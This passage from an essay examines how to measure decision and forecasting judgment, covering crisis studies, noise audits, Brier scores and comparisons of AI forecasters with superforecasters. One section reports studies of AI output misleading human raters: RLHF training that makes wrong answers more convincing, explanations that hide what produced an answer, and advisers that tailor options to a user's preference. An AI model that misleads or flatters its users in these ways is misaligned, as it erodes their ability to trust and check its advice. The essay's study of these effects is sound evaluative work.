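Using separate experts to rate the outcomes was a clear improvement. But anyone who reads the history of a famous crisis learns how it ended, so outcome bias could still have affected the process scores. With only nineteen cases, luck could also have had a large effect on the result. If a study of that size found a strong correlation of 0.6 between process and outcome, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.83.

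The process scores also depended on the accuracy of the histories behind them. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and found that the sources looked incomplete in light of new evidence. Welch questioned both the original study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, early accounts had shown a heroic president making the Soviets back down. If the best documented case had such gaps, the scores for the others are probably even less reliable.

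Raters also have to choose where a decision begins. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes the psychologist Clark McCauley's argument that the Cuban missile crisis involved two decisions. Kennedy's group quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink. It then thought carefully about which response to choose and settled on a naval blockade. A rater who starts with the second decision will give a high score and miss the earlier, hasty choice.

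Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They surveyed 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes, and scored the process themselves from case histories, using definitions they had written for each item. For example, they counted information search as poor if the group failed to pursue available facts that it needed to evaluate its options. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to outcomes. Stress and time pressure mattered very little, which makes it less likely that easy situations produced both the careful meetings and the good results.

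Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book extends the work to 39 cases and reaches similar conclusions. The experts who rated the outcomes did not know the hypotheses, but they probably knew a good deal about how each administration had worked. Remembering the chaotic planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, may lead an expert to rate its results more harshly. Schafer and Crichlow also knew the outcomes when they scored the process. Both kinds of knowledge could make the link between process and outcome look stronger than it is.

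Their model also has many variables for so few cases. In a review of the book, Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat, counts 37, nearly one for each case. Only one of the 11 variables that describe the external situation was statistically significant, and eleven independent tests would produce at least one such result 43% of the time by chance. Several measures of group structure and process were significant, which is harder to attribute to chance. Fulton adds that the model covers only one side, although the adversary's decisions also affect how a crisis ends.

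Studying more crises does not necessarily solve the problem of measuring success. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) coded every American case in a standard crisis database. It found that leaders' traits and the structure of their advisory groups were related to the severity of the violence the United States used, even after accounting for the balance of power. But severity is not a reliable measure of success, because using less force is not always the better decision.

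### Careful failures and instinctive successes

Some decisions scored well and still ended badly. In a 1992 study of ten historical cases, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters sort a fixed set of descriptions by how well each one fit the group. They confirmed Janis's verdict on the seven original cases. But they found that President Carter's advisers showed more vigilance than groupthink before the failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. Steve Smith had used the same rescue as an example of groupthink, but Esser finds Tetlock's analysis more convincing because Smith's was more casual.

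A decision process that looks poor can also precede a good outcome. Before attacking Israel in 1973, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, relied on instinct, dismissed a war minister who refused to plan for the attack, and hid early preparations from the National Defence Council. Most of his advisers thought the war was foolish, but he believed that capturing a little territory would open the way to negotiations. Admirers credit his refusal to follow advice with transforming Egypt's position.

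In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use the Sadat case to question whether good procedure reliably produces good foreign policy. To show that it does, researchers would have to measure which decisions advanced the national interest, and people disagree about how to weigh lives, money and reputation. Friedman and Zeckhauser prefer to compare a leader's predictions with those of colleagues who had similar information. Sadat did well on that test because the war had effects that most of his advisers had thought impossible.

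One case like Sadat's doesn't refute a tendency, since a bad process should sometimes succeed. But Friedman and Zeckhauser also cite an experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which intelligence analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The technique may have made the analysts' estimates slightly less accurate, even though it looks rigorous.

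### Evidence from companies and agencies

Businesses make more decisions than presidents do, so researchers can collect larger samples. In *The case for behavioral strategy* (2010), Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony reported on 1,048 major business decisions. They asked executives how much analysis they had done, what process they had used to reach the decision, and how it had turned out. Process included discussing uncertainties openly and hearing views that contradicted the boss's. It accounted for 53% of the differences in results that their model could explain, while the amount and detail of analysis accounted for only 8%.

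The main weakness is that executives described both the process and the result after the event. A manager may remember a frank debate if the acquisition succeeded, or a boss who wouldn't listen if it failed. The survey would then show a strong link between process and result even if the debates had been equally frank.

Choi and Kim (1999) reduced this problem in a smaller study, *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies. Each team recalled a recent crisis, and its members rated how much the team had shown six of Janis and Mann's symptoms and how well it had resolved the crisis. Choi and Kim then split each team in two and compared one half's ratings of the process with the other half's ratings of the result.

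The correlation between defective decision-making and performance was −0.21, which was not significant. With only 30 teams, the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.53 and 0.16, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong link. Work outside the team, such as getting resources and cooperation from others, had a correlation of 0.56 with performance, down from 0.71 before Choi and Kim separated the raters. Part of that drop may be because half a team gives a less reliable average, but it suggests how much asking the same people about everything can inflate a correlation.

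Choi and Kim's results also suggest that carrying out a decision may matter more than making it. Choi and Kim contrast the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran with Israel's successful raid at Entebbe in 1976. Even a carefully chosen rescue can fail while it is being carried out, and a process checklist that ends with the choice will miss the reason.

Process scores can also be too similar to separate good decision-makers from ordinary ones. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) compared how 20 heads of US federal organisations said they made decisions. Experts had nominated ten of them for outstanding performance, and the researchers had picked the other ten at random. Both groups reported seeking dissent and outside information about equally, but the outstanding executives placed more value on acting decisively.

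A checklist that nearly every senior official already follows can't explain why some do better, so careful process may still be useful despite this result. The sample is also tiny, and the executives described their own habits. But the interviews point to a danger the seven symptoms leave out, which is gathering information after it is time to act.

Laboratory studies give firmer support, because researchers can set problems with known answers. Kelman and colleagues cite a 2001 review, mostly of such studies, in which every process feature that theorists expected to help was associated with better decisions. Good process therefore probably raises the odds of a good decision. The evidence from governments is too weak to show by how much, and a high score is little help in judging whether a particular war was wise.

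### Judging people on their process

If good process helps, a government could reward advisers for how they reason instead of how their advice turns out. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested a form of this in 1992 by asking participants to divide a company's money between products after an earlier investment had gone badly. Those who expected to be judged on their decision process put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people also made better probability judgments when held accountable for their procedure, but not when held accountable for outcomes.

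A longer experiment had a different result. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. People accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for good reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But the people accountable for good reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to others. Forecasters accountable for both kept much of each advantage.

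The growing lead suggests that people learned from their results. Tournament participants see many questions settled within months and can drop methods that don't work. A minister designing a pension reform may wait twenty years to learn whether it worked, so the earlier experiments probably resemble strategic decisions more closely. People who know they will be judged on process may still learn to satisfy the judges.

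### Noise audits

Researchers can also test judgment without knowing the right answer by checking whether people agree with one another. In a noise audit, several people judge the same cases independently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by 10% or 15%. The typical difference was 55% of the average of the two prices.

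Suppose a foreign ministry asks three advisers to estimate the chance that sanctions will succeed in three disputes:

| Dispute | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Fishing | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Pipeline | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Two advisers picked at random differ by about 18 percentage points on the same dispute. To measure the noise, the ministry takes each estimate's distance from the average for that dispute, squares it, and averages the squares. The result is 133, and its square root is about 11.5 points.

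Half of the 133 comes from differences in the advisers' general optimism. A averages 40%, B 50% and C 60%, and the squared distances of these averages from 50% have a mean of 67. The other half comes from advisers reacting differently to particular disputes. For example, B is the least hopeful about the border but the most hopeful about fishing. Training advisers on what "likely" means might correct the differences in general optimism, but it wouldn't explain why B sees the fishing dispute so differently.

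The ministry can run this audit before it imposes any sanctions. The audit will show that at least some of the advisers are wrong, because if A says 50% and C says 90%, they can't both have the right estimate from the same file. Averaging the estimates of four independent advisers would halve the noise.

The advisers could agree and still be wrong, like the hospital reviewers. For repeated estimates of a quantity with a true value, the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the squared noise, where bias is the error the estimates share. Advisers with no bias and 12 points of noise have an average squared error of 144. Advisers who all make the same 20-point mistake have an average squared error of 400, but they would pass the audit perfectly because they have no noise.

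AI advice makes it easier to mistake consistency for good judgment. A ministry that replaced its three advisers with a single model, set to answer without randomness, could quickly reduce its measured noise to zero. If every ministry used the same model, they would also agree, and any mistake in the model would affect them all.

### Consistency within one adviser

An evaluator can also give one adviser the same cases twice. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index for this, building on an idea of the statistician William Cochran. The index divides how much the adviser's answers vary across different cases by how much they vary when the adviser sees the same case again.

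Suppose an adviser gives the border dispute 28% and later 32%, fishing 48% and 52%, and the pipeline 68% and 72%. The averages are 30%, 50% and 70%, which have a variance of 400. The index doubles this to 800, because each average comes from two answers, then divides it by 8, the variance between repeated answers, to give 100. An adviser who answers 48% and 52% for every dispute is just as steady but scores zero for not distinguishing between the cases.

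A high score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, as Weiss and Shanteau acknowledge. An adviser who rated disputes by the alphabetical order of the countries' names could score 100. The index is therefore more useful for identifying poor judges than for confirming that someone is a good one. AI systems are easier to test this way than people, because an evaluator can run each trial without the system remembering the last.

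Other checks look for contradictions between answers. If an adviser gives a ceasefire by June a 60% chance and no ceasefire by June a 55% chance, the total is 115%, so at least one figure is wrong whatever happens. The chance of a ceasefire followed by an election also can't exceed the chance of a ceasefire. Daniel Paleka and colleagues built such tests for AI forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and measured each contradiction by the risk-free profit a trader could make by betting against the forecaster.

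AI forecasters that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This makes consistency checks useful for questions about the distant future. But the finding compares forecasters across many questions, so it doesn't show that a particular forecast is accurate, and a forecaster's predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Developers could also train a model to contradict itself less without teaching it anything about wars or elections.

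### Predicting other skilled judges

Some questions can never be answered, such as how many deaths a lockdown would have prevented in a country that didn't have one. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for these questions in 2021. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median answer of another group with a good forecasting record. If the groups can't communicate, the most obvious way to match the other group's answer is to try to give the correct one.

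Karger and colleagues first tried this method on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters rewarded for matching the other group's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting events correctly. This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try to be right, but weaker evidence that the method works for questions about what might have been, because nobody can check those answers and skilled forecasters may share the same misconception.

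The method also works only if the groups have no better way to predict each other's answers than to find the truth. If both groups consult the same chatbot, each can predict the other's answer by copying the chatbot's. Both would score very well and might learn nothing about the lockdown.

### When AI makes the file look better

An AI system can produce most of what a process rater looks for. In the bank example, a chatbot could add three more options, a paragraph on the cost to taxpayers and a plan for a run on other banks within a minute. These additions would remove at least two of the decision's four symptoms. But if the prime minister had already settled on the guarantee and didn't read them, the decision would be no better.

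The old checklists worked partly because thoroughness took effort. When officials had to write every contingency plan themselves, a plan in the file was a sign that someone had thought about failure. It is a much weaker sign if the plan took no effort to produce.

Experiments show that people's ratings can rise while correctness does not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models in the usual way, by rewarding answers that people approved of, and then asked people to check the models' answers under time pressure. The training made the models no more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

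In an experiment closer to strategic work, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business case designed so that the AI system of the time would mislead them. Consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, yet graders rated their written recommendations higher. Judging the consultants by their written recommendations would therefore have favored the group that was more often wrong.

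An AI adviser's explanation of its reasoning can also mislead raters, because it may leave out what actually produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

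There is also evidence that AI can improve the substance of a review. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people who were given criticisms of text summaries, written by models trained for the task, found about 50% more flaws than people who weren't. A chatbot that points out the missing loss estimate could help the prime minister. None of these experiments scored a strategic decision with and without AI, so they show that inflated process scores are a serious risk, but not how common they are in government.

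Raters can look for evidence that is harder to generate. Kelman and colleagues asked executives for situations in which something they learned while deciding had changed their choice, rather than asking whether they were open-minded. A rater of the bank decision could ask which option the prime minister favoured at noon, what new fact arrived, and what changed as a result. Time stamps would show whether the alternatives reached the prime minister before the choice or were only added to the file afterwards.

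An evaluator can test the AI adviser by submitting the bank case twice with the same facts, changing only a note saying whether the prime minister favours a guarantee or a sale. If each list of options makes the favoured one look best, the adviser is tailoring its seemingly thorough list to its user. A rater who saw only one of the lists could not detect this tailoring.

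## Forecasting accuracy as a measure of judgment

Forecasts are much easier to grade than decisions. A minister considering sanctions will want to know whether the target's economy is about to shrink and whether its government will survive the year. An evaluator can ask an adviser a hundred questions like these, wait a few months and compare the answers with what happened. Most of the questions have a clear answer, and nobody has to work out what would have happened under an untried option. Researchers who want to measure judgment about world affairs therefore mostly measure forecasting.

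A single forecast is as hard to grade as a single decision. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may just have been unlucky, so an evaluator has to grade many forecasts together.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy across many forecasts is their average Brier score. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

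Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance that a ceasefire will last until June, a 30% chance that a government will fall and a 60% chance that an ally will renew its sanctions. The ceasefire lasts, the government survives and the ally drops the sanctions. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, the Brier score, is about 0.15. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

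The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest, as long as their forecasts don't affect which option the leader takes. Lower scores are better, and an adviser who believes an event has a 70% chance would worsen the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25 by saying 90% to sound decisive, or 50% to sound cautious.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two advisers can have similar Brier scores for different reasons. Suppose three advisers forecast whether each of ten disputes will end in a ceasefire, and five do. Adviser A can't tell which disputes are more likely to end in one. B and C pick out the same five as more likely, and four of those end in a ceasefire, as does one of the other five.

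| Adviser | Forecast for the five promising disputes | Forecast for the other five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

A is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events that A gave a 50% chance happened. But A's forecasts are useless to a mediator deciding where to send a team, because they lack discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. B and C discriminate equally well, but C is overconfident.

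The Brier score splits neatly into these parts:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

For C, this is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20. The 0.25 depends only on how often ceasefires happened. The 0.09 is the squared difference between the ceasefire rate in each group (80% or 20%) and the overall rate of 50%. The 0.04 is the squared difference between C's forecast for each group and the ceasefire rate in that group, such as 100% against 80%.

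Calibration errors are often easy to repair. A ministry that knows C's habits can read "certain" as 80% and end up with the same forecasts as B, but no such adjustment would improve A's forecasts.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

A good Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The fairest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

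Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score. It divides the probability one side gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other side gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. If an AI team gave an event a 60% chance and a human team gave it 75%, the AI team scores −22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the AI team scores +47, because it gave that outcome 40% and the human team gave it 25%. A score of zero means the two did equally well.

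### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts from 1987 to 2003. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises the results. Many experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Experts who distrusted grand theories and drew on many sources did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

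From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a larger test, a tournament in which five teams answered hundreds of questions about world events, mostly a month to a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Its combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. They also beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% or 30%.

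Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status the next year, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. Some of this persistence may come from putting superforecasters in teams together, since teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. But among all the forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. This is much stronger evidence of lasting skill than anyone has found for heads of government, and the project could gather it because it asked hundreds of questions whose answers later became known.

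### Scoring the forecasts that governments receive

Volunteers in forecasting tournaments differ in most ways from the analysts who brief a cabinet. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Unusually, the unit attached numerical probabilities to its judgments, and outside experts tracked the outcomes.

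The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for outcome variance − 0.182 for discrimination + 0.016 for calibration error). Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. They were most underconfident about hard questions and questions that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%. This reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it.

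The best volunteer in the second year of the US tournament scored 0.07 on the same scale, almost the same as the Canadian analysts, but that doesn't make them equally skilled. The analysts chose what to forecast, whereas the tournament's organisers left out questions with obvious answers. One of the analysts' published examples is that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, and such forecasts are often safe.

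Vague wording also limits what an audit can cover. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that used words like "could" and forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. They estimated that including either group would have raised the Brier score to no more than 0.10. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. Few governments could repeat the exercise today, because most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021).

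Friedman found the opposite fault, overconfidence, in a much larger group. Nearly 1,900 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, most of them students at defence colleges, judged how likely statements were to be true. One was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Those answers have an average Brier score of about 0.35, so the officials would have done better by answering 50%.

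Officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, compared with 33 points at the high end of the scale. Friedman suggests this tendency could help explain why both sides in a war often expect to win. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

The two sets of results can both be right. The Canadian analysts wrote their forecasts as part of their work and had time to research them, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers to 30 or 40 questions, mostly about present facts. People also tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, so the choice of questions affects the result. Friedman accepts that the survey measures intuition rather than considered judgment. But leaders sometimes rely on intuition, and Friedman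 cites as an example the Bush administration's assumption that the US military could easily stabilise Iraq.

### AI systems and the 2024 superforecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

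If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill but don't prove it.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, though they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the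 result, but the US tournament supports its point about teams.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by recruiting professional forecasters each season. In spring 2026, ten of them had three days to answer each of 99 questions and could discuss their forecasts. Bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their scores on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on these 99.

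| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The spring figures come from Metaculus's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The summer score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and its interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 reported there.

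A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. If results varied as much as they did that season, an evaluator would need about 34 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Detecting the spring 2026 gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons of 99 questions each, and detecting a gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000.

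An inconclusive comparison can still be informative. Even at the unfavourable end of the spring interval, the AI team assigned about 5% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. That is roughly the difference between forecasts of 67% and 70%, which few ministers would notice. The measured gap was smaller in summer, but the interval was wider, so the evidence that the two teams are close is slightly weaker than in spring.

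The close result applies only to a team of the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals each beat every bot, and in summer four did. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. A government that consults many AI systems and takes the middle answer could therefore do worse than one that first finds out which systems forecast well.

The gap may also stay small because chance limits how well anyone can predict politics. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that such a limit exists, that skilled people are already near it, and that AI will therefore not do much better. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, calls the existence of such a limit the key question. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, evaluators will need thousands of questions to tell the best forecasters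 apart.

### Winning a cup

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system from Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, while the best human had 621. When the cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported, and no AI had won it before.

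Winning over fifty questions still depends a lot on luck. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer cup, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to about 40th. The cup shows that AI systems can now compete with the best human forecasters, but not whether they are better.

Sixteen questions are even less informative, especially if the answers are related. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market, on 16 US Senate races. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The Democrat won, but a loss would have cut the superforecasters' lead from 0.015 to about 0.004. Superforecasters were also more confident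 than the market in the Democrats in Ohio and Michigan, who both won. A national swing to the Democrats would have helped all of these forecasts, so the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 independent questions would.

### Beating the price on the screen

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each question it takes from a prediction market. A system could score well by repeating that price, which already combines the judgments of many people. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, had beaten the price they were shown. By August 2026, 442 had done significantly worse than the price. After allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus found none that had demonstrably beaten it.

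On ForecastBench's 100-point scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the market price scores about 70.9. On market questions, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Each lead over copying the price would be statistically significant if tested alone. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation in an earlier tournament, but weaker for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it topped this leaderboard.

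Ordinary models forecast much better when they see the market price. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. These were simple models that lacked the leading systems' tools, so the leading systems probably depend on the price less. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, but 0.994 leaves little room for independent judgment.

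The institute has not published a separate reply, though it had already disclosed that the best models on market questions all saw the crowd's forecast. It told Dominus that entrants can search for information, so it judges them against the price on the day their forecasts are due. That price is ten days newer than the one in the question, which makes it harder to beat. The criticism does not refute the institute's main claim, because AI systems may well match superforecasters even if neither group can be shown to beat the market. Dominus objects mainly to how other people use the result.

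Matching a market's accuracy without relying on its prices would be a considerable achievement for the system. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which events generally happened about as often as forecasting platforms predicted, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But a leader planning a secret rescue has no market price to consult. An adviser that mostly adjusts market prices would lose much of its accuracy there, and this weakness would not show in its ForecastBench score.

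### Questions that nobody scores

The questions in these tests also differ from the ones leaders face. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were all due to be settled within about five months, while the effects of a pension reform take decades to appear. Kokotajlo reports that world events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so after five or ten. Testing an AI system's ten-year forecasts would take ten years, and by then the system would be long out of date.

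Leaders also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a banking crisis if the government raises interest rates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

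Good forecasters can also fail together when the world changes quickly. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A leader deciding how to regulate AI would therefore have reason to distrust even forecasters with excellent records on elections and wars.

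## Whether better forecasts mean better decisions

Forecasting scores don't measure everything a good decision requires. Suppose the prime minister facing a bank failure has an adviser who can forecast perfectly, including whether depositors will panic on Monday and how markets will react to a guarantee. The prime minister still has to decide whether the aim is to save the bank or to protect its customers. Someone has to propose options, such as a sale, before the adviser can forecast their results. Ministers then have to weigh taxpayers' money against savers' losses, act before the markets open and make sure officials can carry out the plan.

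Researchers who use forecasting accuracy as a proxy for decision quality usually assume only that more accurate forecasts lead to better choices if everything else stays the same, but even that isn't always true.

### A worse forecast and a better decision

Suppose engineers find a crack in a dam above a town. Evacuating the town would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of harm if the dam burst. The government should therefore evacuate if the chance of a burst exceeds 10%. The true chance is 15%.

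If the true risk is 15%, adviser A's forecast of 8% has a squared error of 0.0049 (0.07²), and adviser B's forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.0625 (0.25²). A is far more accurate, but only B's forecast leads the government to evacuate. Over 100 such cases, believing A would result in about $1.5 billion of harm, compared with $1 billion spent on evacuations if the government believed B.

B would be the worse adviser if evacuation cost $20 million, because the threshold would then be 20% and the government should not evacuate. A misleads governments whose threshold is between 8% and 15%, and B misleads those whose threshold is between 15% and 40%. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average loss from A's mistakes is 0.00245 of the harm at stake, and the average loss from B's is 0.03125, exactly half their squared errors. The Brier score therefore measures the value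 of forecasts for the decisions of an imaginary government that is equally likely to have any threshold.

An evaluator who knows what a real leader would lose from each action under each outcome can score forecasts by decision value instead. For each case, the evaluator identifies the action the forecast favours and the loss it would have led to, given what happened. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, judges disaster management in a similar way. She said at a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that success means reducing harm, such as having 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000.

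### Weather forecasts scored by their costs

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a conventional physics-based weather model with a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. The models scored similarly on standard measures of accuracy for temperature. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated European farmers who used forecasts from 2021 to decide whether to pay for frost protection.

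With forecasts 15 days ahead, using the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 15% for farmers whose crops die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for farmers whose crops suffer in mild cold. In a similar test on heat warnings, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 9% when the danger began at high temperatures.

The models differed little when wind farm operators used them to decide how much power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because those decisions depended on the whole range of wind speeds, so an ordinary accuracy score suited them. This fits the dam example, where squared error matches decision value if all thresholds matter equally.

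The farmers in the simulation trusted the forecasts completely and always took the action with the lowest expected cost. Raeth and Ludwig had to invent the costs because they couldn't find any published by real decision-makers. They also checked the two models against different weather records, which may have affected the comparison. The exact percentages may not hold on real farms, but the dam example shows why such reversals can happen. Governments would find this kind of scoring harder, because ministers often disagree about how bad a war would be.

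### Short-range skill and long-range questions

Most forecasting scores come from questions that are answered within about a year. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other forecasters how likely certain countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes. The last answers became known in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts.

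| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On both topics, they beat a rule built with advance knowledge of how often changes would happen. Forecasts up to 25 years ahead can therefore be informative, at least about things that change slowly.

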